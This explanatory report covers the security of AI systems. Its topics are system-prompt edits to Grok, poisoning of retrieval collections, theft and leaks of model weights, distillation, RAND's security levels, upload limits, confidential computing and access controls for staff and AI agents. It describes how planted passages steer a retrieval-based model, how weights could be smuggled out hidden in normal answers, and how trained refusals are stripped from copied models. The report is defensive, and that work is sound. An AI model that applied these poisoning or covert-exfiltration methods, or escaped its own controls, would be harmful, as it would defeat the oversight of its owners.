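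Access controls don't prevent changes that the owner wants to make. The New York Times tested how xAI's deliberate edits affected Grok by asking it 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by the 11 July prompt. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left, so the prompt did not fully control Grok's answers. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is further evidence that the prompts caused the shift.

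One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the data suggested the left. NPR says right-wing political violence has been more frequent and more deadly, so an approved instruction had made Grok answer a factual question wrongly. Access records for that edit would show only routine work by authorised staff.

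### Documents the system looks up

A chatbot that uses retrieval receives passages from stored documents along with its instructions. To choose them, a program first turns every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things have similar lists. It does the same with the question. If **q** is the question's list and **d** is a passage's, a common measure of how well they match is

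similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| × |**d**|)

The program gives the model the few passages with the highest scores. An attacker who can add text to the collection must therefore write something that scores highly for a certain question and leads the model to the wrong answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that this takes very little text. The researchers added five passages for each question they targeted to a collection of millions, and got the answer they wanted 90% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model receives only a few passages from it. If the program passes on the five best matches and all five are the attacker's, the model receives no genuine passages.

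*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one false passage per question, and reports that it worked better than existing attacks on several datasets. Needing only one passage makes the attack more worrying for a business, because one is easier to insert and harder to notice than five. The attack can also succeed when the model receives genuine passages alongside the false one.

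*PoisonedRAG* tested defences against its attack and found them insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoned answers from the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. A business that rents its model usually cannot see these values.

These success rates apply to questions the attackers picked in advance. Real users may word a question differently, so that the planted text scores lower. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one might handle contradictory passages better or worse. The 90% success rate is good evidence that the attack can work, but not an estimate of how often it would work on a current product.

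### A company assistant with shared documents

Suppose the bank also has an assistant that answers employees' questions from a shared folder of policies, which 300 of them can edit. One policy says that any payment above £10,000 to a new supplier needs a phone call to confirm the account details. An employee who is working with a fraudster changes the figure to £50,000. Because he has edited the genuine policy, he doesn't have to write a passage that outscores it. The assistant now tells everyone who asks that a £40,000 payment to a new supplier needs no call.

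If the bank tests the assistant by comparing its answers with the documents, the assistant will get a perfect score. The test has to use a separate list of correct answers that the people who edit the folder cannot change.

Locking the payments policy would not be enough if the assistant also searches other folders. The similarity score depends on how well a passage matches the question, not on who wrote it. A false rule about supplier payments on the social club's page could therefore reach the model alongside the official one, or instead of it. In effect, anyone who can add text to a place the assistant searches can change its policies. The bank could have the assistant search only an approved folder for questions about payments and show which document each answer came from.

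Honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud. If someone leaves last year's policy in the folder, the assistant may quote it as current. Discarded instructions came back into use at xAI in a similar way.

### Speed, reversibility and traces

| Change | When it takes effect | How the owner can undo it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or setting | With the next request | Restore the old text or value, if somebody kept it | A readable difference between versions, if the company records them all |
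| Stored document | When the search program next reads the file | Restore the file and update the search program's copy | The file's edit history; often no record of which answers used it |
| Weights | When the service loads the altered file, which takes time to prepare | Reload a clean copy, if one exists | A changed fingerprint, but nothing that a person can read |

Prompt edits are so easy to make and undo that companies also use them to work around faults in the weights. In July 2025, xAI used one to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's views before giving its own. xAI wrote in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). Willison (2025) links to the public GitHub record of such an edit, which shows the words xAI changed. But a prompt edit can't always correct a model's behaviour. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct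 Grok's politics through the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model for his failure, according to Maginative (2025).

Restoring the text also doesn't undo what people did while it was wrong. If employees ask the bank's assistant about supplier payments 40 times a day and somebody corrects the policy after three days, the assistant will have given up to 120 wrong answers. Unless the bank has logged which passages went into each answer, it will have to go through three days of payments to find out who relied on the wrong answers.

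## Copying models and training data

The bank can't undo copying the way it can restore a policy document that somebody has changed. A thief who has copied the fraud model's weights, or the payments it was trained on, still has them after the bank closes his account and changes every password. The theft won't show up in the monthly report either, because the bank's own model works as before.

### What the owner loses

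The obvious loss when a model is copied is the developer's commercial lead. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief would pay only the running cost, and $78 million would cover more than 15 trillion tokens.

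A copied model also runs outside the owner's safeguards. A company that serves a model itself can filter requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can do none of this when someone else runs the weights. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, as the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show. If a developer's objectives include giving no help to criminals, a copy can undermine that objective, and the developer cannot monitor how the copy is used.

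Stealing training data harms the people in the data as well as the owner. The bank's customers can't change their payment histories after a theft, although the bank can soon replace its model. The labels also make the data more useful to a criminal than an ordinary list of payments. If he knows that certain payments were fraudulent and finds them labelled "honest", he learns which frauds the bank misses.

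A criminal can also study a stolen model to find inputs that fool the original. Suppose the bank freezes an account as soon as the model stops a payment, and the model stops nine frauds in ten. A criminal who tests ideas on the live system has a one-in-ten chance with each account. With a copy, he can test 1,000 ideas, find the 100 or so that pass, and send only those. All of them will get through until the bank changes something. If it retrains the model and the new version catches 60% of them, his success rate falls to 40%, still four times his rate without the copy. Frequent retraining makes a stolen model less useful, but the bank would have to do it without knowing whether anyone had stolen one.

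### Leaked and stolen weights

Developers sometimes share model weights with researchers or customers who agree not to pass them on. Meta shared its Llama model with approved researchers in early 2023, and by March anyone could download it. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that had appeared online under the name Miqu. The leak had come from an early customer. RAND cites press reports of both incidents and counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

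These leaks came from recipients who had legitimate copies, so nobody had to break in. The developers' passwords and firewalls did not protect files on other people's computers. A contract may deter a recipient from leaking or let the owner sue afterwards, if the owner can tell whose copy it was. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested hidden marks in the weights that help trace a stolen model, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove. An owner who gave each recipient a differently marked copy could find out who had leaked the model, but could not get it back.

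In extortion cases that Google described in 2026, attackers stole ordinary businesses' own models, including one from a healthcare company. There seems to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading developer's most capable model. The outsiders who reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview sent it requests but did not obtain its weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose that nine in ten such thefts stay secret, and that somebody thinks it equally likely that there has been one theft or none. After hearing of no theft, he should still put the chance of one at

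(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

The silence has moved him only from 50% to 47%.

### Designs and code

A rival can also save years of work by stealing knowledge of how to build and train a model. In late January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

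While working at Google, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another, and he told investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

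The secrets in the case concerned the infrastructure for training and running models, not model weights. Copying them would not have changed how Google's models worked. The evidence is much stronger than in ByteDance's case against its intern, because a jury heard it for 11 days and reached a verdict.

Information of this kind is easy to move. If a page holds 500 words at about six bytes each, 2,000 pages are about six million bytes, which would take under a minute to send over a slow connection of one megabit (a million bits) a second. Diagrams would make the files larger, but a hundred times as much data would still take less than an hour and a half. To prevent such a theft by limiting how much data employees send, a company would have to stop them from sending almost anything.

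*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's first study, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose techniques were two years out of date would have needed about eight times as much computing power to get the same result, which gives a rough measure of how much computing power a thief could save by stealing newer techniques.

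Techniques are harder to guard than weights because they aren't all in one place. An engineer may keep them in code and in notes on her laptop, discuss them with colleagues, and remember them when she changes jobs. She might give one away by answering a question after a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers of every skill level could exploit such human weaknesses.

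Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the knowledge so that fewer people know a whole method. This may slow progress, because researchers can't discuss their work freely. At the strictest security levels, the company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communications. They expect protecting techniques to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, since a company can secure a file without changing how everyone works. They accept that a developer may sensibly protect its weights well and its techniques only moderately.

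### Imitation through a model's answers

A competitor can imitate a model without taking any files by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training its own model to answer in the same way. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Disputes arise when a company distils somebody else's model against the terms of service.

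Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. The prompts focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

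The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 of the sixteen million exchanges each. Over a month, that would be about 23 a day, which a keen legitimate user might send. A limit on each account would therefore have done little. Closing individual accounts didn't work either, because the resellers that supplied them opened new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic now looks for the same kinds of request across many accounts, shares what it finds with other companies, and checks more carefully who is behind accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

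Anthropic made the attribution itself and says it is highly confident in it, based on IP addresses, technical data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It has not published this evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. OpenAI is also a competitor, but the two complaints together are more convincing than either alone.

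It is much less clear how much the imitators gained. Anthropic says that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the gain can't be judged from the number of exchanges. At 1,000 tokens an answer, 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but it could be a useful addition to the much smaller sets of examples used in later training. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from answers alone usually perform much worse than the original.

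Anthropic thinks the imitations are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that wants to copy Claude's coding ability has little reason to collect its refusals. The company could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic would have no say in them.

The bank faces a smaller version of the problem, because a criminal could use its responses to many payments to build a rough imitation of the fraud model. The bank can slow him down by revealing less. Telling a customer only whether a payment has gone through reveals at most one bit of information per attempt, while returning a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could reveal up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

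### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study described what it would take to stop the theft of a leading developer's model weights. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and on records of past attacks. It lists 38 ways to get at the weights, sorted into nine groups. Some are common in other areas of computer security, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Others include bribery, eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, and a military takeover of the building.

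The study then rates from 1 to 5 how likely different attackers are to succeed by each route. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for criminals and employees but open to states. A company that considers only the attacks it has seen may overlook these. The scores are averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates, and the experts disagreed most about states.

RAND defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

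| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target they can find | A second login check; records of who has used the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
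| 4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in use for customers; eight layers |

A company can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more in another. Suppose an attacker can try ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the company closes one route completely, the chance only falls to about 17%. This is why RAND emphasises finding forgotten copies. If a researcher's test server holds a second set of weights, an attacker may be able to steal it without facing the defences around the first.

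The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the framework to techniques, with 44 routes and a separate set of five levels. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for level 5, assuming an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This means starting now on whatever takes longest, such as new buildings and chips with better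 security features. The requirements are mainly meant for a company whose AI systems are close to doing its research for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, proposes a national effort with the same aim.

Thiergart and colleagues also admit they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks.

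Developers' promises are less definite. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and most such efforts remain voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the level 5 draft, but this doesn't commit their employers to it.

The exclusions in such a promise matter as much as the measures. A promise to meet RAND's level 2 does not cover the company's own employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 covers a disgruntled engineer, but not one working for a foreign intelligence service with its full resources behind him. Even at the higher levels, RAND mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign. It warns that weights are much harder to protect from an intelligence service willing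 to operate against companies in its own country.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

The weights of a large model take up far more space than most things a spy would want to steal. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore argued in 2024 for capping the total amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who controls those machines can't get all the weights out in a reasonable time.

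One terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At one megabit a second, it takes 100 times as long, or about 93 days. The delay gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability

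(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 5%, the 22-hour theft succeeds about 95% of the time and the 93-day theft less than 1% of the time. A limit built into the hardware also keeps working when the attacker has taken over the software.

This calculation assumes that the thief has to move the full terabyte. Brown and colleagues found that compression could shorten a theft from months to days. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would cut the 93 days to about six and raise the thief's chance of success to 74%. Their main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the same compression would work on the largest models. A developer would still be unwise to base its limit on the size of the original file.

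A popular chatbot is harder to protect by limiting outgoing data, because it has to send its users so much text. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* gives the example of a service that has to allow 800 gigabytes of answers a day, which would let a thief remove 1,000 gigabytes of weights in a day and a quarter. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit would delay a thief by about one day.

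A reader of that article reasonably objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. To stay hidden, a thief could divert only a small part of the traffic, which would take 100 days at 1%. The thief might instead hide the stolen data inside normal-looking answers, so that customers would see no failed requests to complain about.

A defender can check a model's answers for hidden data by running some of the prompts again. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but if the service fixes the random numbers in advance, a second machine can work out which answer the model should have given. Hidden data would show up as unexpected choices of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that such checks could lengthen a two-day theft to more than a year. The checks don't stop the theft by themselves,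 but the service could hold back any answer that fails.

Two uncompromised machines sometimes produce slightly different outputs, so one unexpected token doesn't prove theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that adds up the evidence after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught thieves who did not know the random numbers. Some thieves who knew them went undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

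Leaking a terabyte of weights at 0.03 bits a token would take about 270 trillion tokens. In February 2024, ChatGPT was producing 100 billion words a day, or about 133 billion tokens. At that rate the theft would take 2,000 days even if the thief controlled every answer, and the test would probably catch the thief long before then. Compression and today's greater traffic would both shorten the time. Even if the test protected the weights, it could still let out a 256-bit encryption key for something else, which would need only about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words.

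RAND found "heated debate" among its experts about limits on output. Some considered the limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. Both views can be right, depending on how large the weights are compared with the data that must leave. A research group that uses a model internally can set a very low limit, whereas a public chatbot needs other defences as well. Thiergart and colleagues state this condition in their draft and suggest processing the model's output first to reduce how much data has to leave. They would require anyone who needs to move more than the limit to carry it on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

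Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Roy Rinberg, a researcher on the subject. Rinberg is probably well informed, since one of his co-authors, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic, but his statement doesn't show how low the limits are.

An ordinary business should not adopt these numbers. If the bank's fraud model is a 100-megabyte file, a thief could send it out at one megabit a second in 13 minutes. The model only has to return a decision on each payment, and at 100 bytes a decision, a million payments a month come to 100 megabytes. If the bank capped outgoing data at that monthly total, a thief would need a month to send out one copy and would have to block every genuine decision to do it.

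### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted files on disk and in transit. But to run a model, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights into memory, where an administrator of the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory too. The processor decrypts the data only inside the protected part of the chip, and encrypts the results before they leave it.

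The owner also needs to know that the machine is running the right software. When the machine starts, its chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The owner's key server compares the fingerprint with an approved list and releases the key to the weights only if it finds a match. If somebody has altered the software to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint will be different and the weights will stay encrypted.

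This is especially useful to a business that runs its own model on rented machines. The bank could keep its fraud model from the cloud company's administrators, who would otherwise be insiders unknown to the bank. It does not protect against the bank's own engineer if he can approve new software, because he could approve a version that copies the weights. It also does not prevent a thief from using the model's answers to build an imitation.

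In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but they did not think it was ready for regular use on AI models. Two years later there were still gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which many companies use for AI, depends partly on the computer's main processor, so the chip can't protect the weights by itself. They also warn that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations that the system permits individually.

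Manufacturers' security promises also don't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware. Researchers published such attacks in 2025. A data centre technician might be able to carry them out, and confidential computing should guard against such insiders. The owner therefore still needs locks, cameras and some reason to trust whoever runs the building. Thiergart and colleagues want future chips to resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and perhaps to erase it when they detect an attack.

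Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which improvements mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, which suggests that the experts don't expect technical defences to be enough. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module, a device that would hold the weights and let people use but not copy them, came eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective proposals.

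Three of the authors have a financial interest in the results. They work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and standards for such tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this, and RAND's reviewers checked for bias. The concern applies less to confidential computing, which Irregular doesn't list among its services. With so few participants, a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little.

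### Whether theft matters when open models are close behind

Stricter security costs money and slows research, so a developer may ask whether it is worthwhile. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a thief could wait four months and legally download an equally good model for free. One estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which would make four months of better techniques worth a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. A state that spent years preparing a theft would therefore gain little.

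This argument is fairly strong for a general-purpose model already on sale, but weaker for one that a company has not released. For instance, a thief who stole Claude Mythos Preview while only selected defenders had it could have attacked systems those defenders had not yet repaired. A company may also keep its best models for its own research. The gap between open models and the company's released models would then understate what a thief could gain, and a lead of a few months could matter more if AI systems were speeding up the research.

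The gap between open and closed models may be small partly because of copying. If Anthropic is right about distillation, some open models are close behind because their makers trained them on closed models' answers. In that case, the small gap wouldn't be a reason for a developer to stop guarding its models, since better protection might widen it.

The average gap is irrelevant for most businesses. No open model contains the bank's customer records, and a criminal who wants to know which payments the bank lets through needs the bank's own model or a good imitation of it, even if an excellent open fraud model exists. A small business that builds its chatbot on a public model has little reason to protect the weights, which anyone can download, and should spend the money on protecting its customers' data.

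## Limiting privileged access

Encryption and upload limits do little against an engineer whose job includes approving the software that handles the weights. A business can't remove such rights from everyone, because someone has to start training runs, install new models and edit prompts. But it can limit how many people hold these rights, how long they hold them, and what each person can do alone. Most of these controls are older than machine learning. For example, banks required two signatures on large cheques long before they had computers.

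### Accounts and permissions

The simplest control is to give every person and every program a separate account. Suppose six engineers at the bank share one login for the machines that train the fraud model, and somebody uses it to start a run on altered data. The log will show the time and the account, but any of the six could have done it. With separate accounts the log would point to one of them, and knowing this may discourage people from trying. Separate accounts also make a theft easier to contain. If the chatbot, a test program and an analyst's spreadsheet all use the same API key, the bank can't cancel a stolen key without stopping all three.

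The owner of a separate account can still misuse it. A name in a log also does not prove who used the account, since if someone steals an engineer's password, the log records the thief's actions under the engineer's name. Staff can also defeat the control by sharing logins, often because the proper way to get access is slow.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights needed for its task, and only for as long as the task requires them. Google advises companies to minimise internal access to models, weights and datasets, both in storage and in production. For instance, an engineer who tests the fraud model has to send it payment data and read the scores, but she doesn't need to open the weights file. If she has no access to that file, somebody who steals her account can query the model but can't download it.

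Rights can combine in ways that a list of permissions doesn't show. A data scientist at a bank may have no permission to open customers' payment records but be able to edit the training code, which runs with permission to read all of them. Any code he adds can read them too. The bank therefore has to check what each person can make a program do, as well as what they can open themselves. Least privilege also fails where the job and the abuse need the same right. For example, a fraud analyst who needs to relabel payments for work can also relabel a friend's.

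A business can also grant a right only on request and for a fixed time. Suppose an engineer installs a new fraud model once a month and needs two hours each time. If she has a permanent right to replace the production weights, a thief who gets into her account can replace them at any time. If the right expires after two hours, her account has it for only 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.27% of the time, so a thief who gets in at a random time almost certainly can't replace the weights.

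He can still wait for the next installation or request the right himself, so the control depends on who checks the requests. If a program grants them all automatically, the control delays him by only a few seconds. Companies usually also keep an emergency route for urgent repairs, and staff may start using it every week if they find ordinary requests slow. Long training runs complicate the control too, because a run may need the data for weeks while the engineer who started it needs her own rights for an hour. The company can give the run its own right to read the data and withdraw that right when the run finishes.

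### Requiring more than one person

Separation of duties means dividing a task between people so that nobody can do all of it alone. At the bank, one person might train the fraud model, another choose its test cases and a third install it. The engineer who trains the model could still weaken it, but he couldn't also pick easy test cases to hide the damage. Microsoft, in its security guidance for AI applications, recommends a similar division between model developers, security reviewers and the operators who deploy models.

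The division of work fails if people's access rights don't match their duties. Developers who can write to the folder the service loads its weights from can install a model without the operator. The division also fails when the second person can't judge what the first has done. An operator can't tell by looking at a file of weights whether somebody has altered it, so he will install a doctored model without noticing. A small firm with one administrator can't divide the work this way, although the owner could keep the test cases herself.

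Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive action. It works best when the approver can see what is being approved. For a change to the system prompt, the approver can compare the old and new wording. New weights require other evidence, such as test results for that exact file and a record of the data and code that produced it. Microsoft's guidance calls for a security review of scanning results, a check on where the training data came from and the business owner's consent before a model goes live.

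The second person may approve a request without reading it, particularly if she gets dozens a day or the request comes from her manager. The requester may swap the file after she has approved it, unless the software ties her approval to the file's fingerprint. An administrator who can create accounts may create a second one for himself and use it to approve his own request.

People can also ignore a rule that exists only on paper. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process to change Grok's prompt. Microsoft describes a setting in its cloud service that blocks any model not on an approved list, and it advises customers to test the setting by trying to deploy an unlisted one. The bank could test its prompt rule the same way, by asking an engineer to publish a harmless change without approval and checking whether the software blocks it.

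### Forty administrators or six

The number of people who hold a right has a large effect on the risk. Suppose 40 administrators can replace a company's production weights, and each has an independent 1% chance per year that an intruder takes over the account. The chance that intruders get at least one account is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If the company requires two administrators to approve new weights, one stolen account is not enough. The chance of at least two is what remains after subtracting the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

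1 − 0.99⁴⁰ − (40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1%

With six administrators, the same formulas give 5.9% and 0.15%. A company that goes from 40 administrators who can act alone to six who can't would cut its yearly risk from one in three to about one in 700. The one-in-700 figure slightly overstates the risk because it counts any two thefts in the same year, whereas an intruder needs both accounts at the same time.

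But these figures hold only if the thefts are independent, which is unrealistic. Administrators at one company usually sign in through the same service, use laptops with the same software and call the same help desk when they lose a password. An intruder who breaks into the sign-in service may get every account at once. One theft can also lead to another, because a request for approval looks genuine when it comes from a colleague's real account.

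Suppose half of each administrator's 1% annual risk comes from a shared weakness. Each year, there is then a 0.5% chance that all the accounts are compromised together, plus a chance of about 0.5% for each account separately. The chance of losing at least two accounts becomes about 2.2% with 40 administrators and 0.54% with six. Cutting the number from 40 to six makes the risk about four times smaller, instead of the 42 times smaller it would be if the risks were independent, and no further cut can bring it below 0.5%. With six administrators, the company would gain more by making the accounts less alike, for example by giving some administrators a physical security key that the help desk can't reset.

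A company should still have more than one administrator. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. A company with only one model administrator could be similarly locked out if that person fell out with the company or became ill.

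### Review, removal and logs

People accumulate access rights as they change jobs. Years after moving from the training team to customer support, an engineer may still have a forgotten right to overwrite model weights. In a periodic review, the owner lists who can do what and removes the rights people no longer need. If the bank holds a review every 90 days, an unneeded right lasts 45 days on average, provided the reviewers notice it.

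A manager asked to review a list of 300 permissions will probably approve them all without checking each one if the системa offers a "confirm all" button. The list may also omit a copy of the model weights on a forgotten server, which is why Google recommends an inventory of all the data, code and models that an AI application uses.

Reviews should cover programs as well as people. KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on AI from an internal auditor's point of view, quotes a warning about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. If the bank's marketing department has connected its mailing list to the fraud score, a routine update to the model could change which customers receive offers without the engineers knowing.

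The bank should close a person's account on the day they leave, because the next review may be months away and they could otherwise log in and corrupt the next training run. Closing the account may not cancel API keys they created or sessions still open on their phone, and the bank can easily miss a contractor's departure if the contractor's employer doesn't report it. Administrators may also put off closing an account because the nightly retraining runs under it and would stop. Giving such jobs their own accounts avoids this problem. Closing accounts promptly does not stop someone from taking material before they resign, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

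To stop administrators from erasing records of their own actions, the company can immediately send each log entry to a separate system that they cannot change. Microsoft recommends logging attempts to register a model, approval decisions, deployments and access, and keeping every version of the system prompt with the reason for each change.

A log of administrators' actions, kept on a separate system, can discourage abuse and help a later investigation, but only if somebody reads it. It doesn't block an action as it happens. Administrators may still be able to switch off logging on their own machines, so the separate system should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. The entries also won't show why an authorised person made a change.

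### Whether AI needs controls of its own

A company could apply nearly all of these controls to other computer systems, such as payroll. In its 2018 matrix, KPMG rated most access risks low in AI specificity, meaning that an auditor would find much the same risks in other systems.

The firm's paper from the same year takes a similar view. It grew out of workshops in London with internal auditors from five large British companies, and it lists unauthorised access, badly managed changes and poor continuity planning as IT risks that also apply to AI. KPMG still seems to hold this view. Its *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026) covers only risks specific to AI and tells readers to combine its advice with their existing access and security controls.

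The 2018 paper also makes a good argument for the other side. Companies normally keep development systems separate from live ones and put different people in charge of each. KPMG asked how this could work if an AI system changed its own weights and put the new version into use with no human involved. It suggested that the system might have to wait for testing and approval, but doubted that a company could always prove that no unapproved change had been made. A fraud model that learned continuously from each day's payments would raise this problem, since there would be no engineer's request for a colleague to approve.

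Microsoft publishes separate controls for AI, one of which is to use only approved models. But it maps that control to several general security standards, including NIST's main catalogue and the payment card industry's rules, so the control overlaps with existing security practice. Software that restricts who can overwrite a file works the same way for model weights as for payroll records.

Companies still have to learn where to apply the old controls. An experienced auditor will ask who can change the payroll program, but may not think to ask who can edit the folder of policies that a chatbot reads or the labels on last year's payments. Editing either can change what an AI system does. The "low" rating is reasonable for the controls themselves, but it could mislead a company into thinking that its existing list of sensitive files is complete.

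### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent needs permission to open files, run programs or send messages. The easiest way to grant this permission is to let the agent use the account of the person who set it up. The agent then has all of that person's rights, and the log can't show whether the person or the agent took a given action. It is safer to give the agent its own account, with a named owner, narrow permissions and an expiry date.

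Suppose the bank uses an agent to retrain its fraud model every week. The agent needs to read the curated payments, start one training run within a fixed budget and save the result in a holding area. It doesn't need to edit labels, see the test cases, install the model or create other accounts. The head of fraud modelling owns the agent's account, which closes after 90 days unless she renews it. If she leaves, a colleague takes over the account or the bank closes it. Without these rules, the account might still give access to every customer's payments years after the bank had stopped using the agent.

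Google treats least privilege as the upper limit on what an agent may do, and thinks permissions within that limit should adapt to each request. An agent filling in a form, for example, should share only the information appropriate to that form. Google also recommends that users approve any action that alters their data, and that companies log what the agent does and which tools it uses.

Narrow permissions are harder to set when an agent serves people with different access rights. If a bank's assistant can open every folder, an employee who isn't allowed to read the salary file can ask the assistant what the file contains. For each question, the bank's software should limit the assistant to files that the person asking is allowed to open.

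Speed is another difficulty. KPMG asked in a 2018 paper whether controls can act as quickly as risks materialise. An agent that makes one change every ten seconds makes 8,640 in a day, so a manager who reads its log each morning may find the damage already done. A limit that the software enforces, such as 50 changes an hour without further approval, takes effect without waiting for the manager to read the log.

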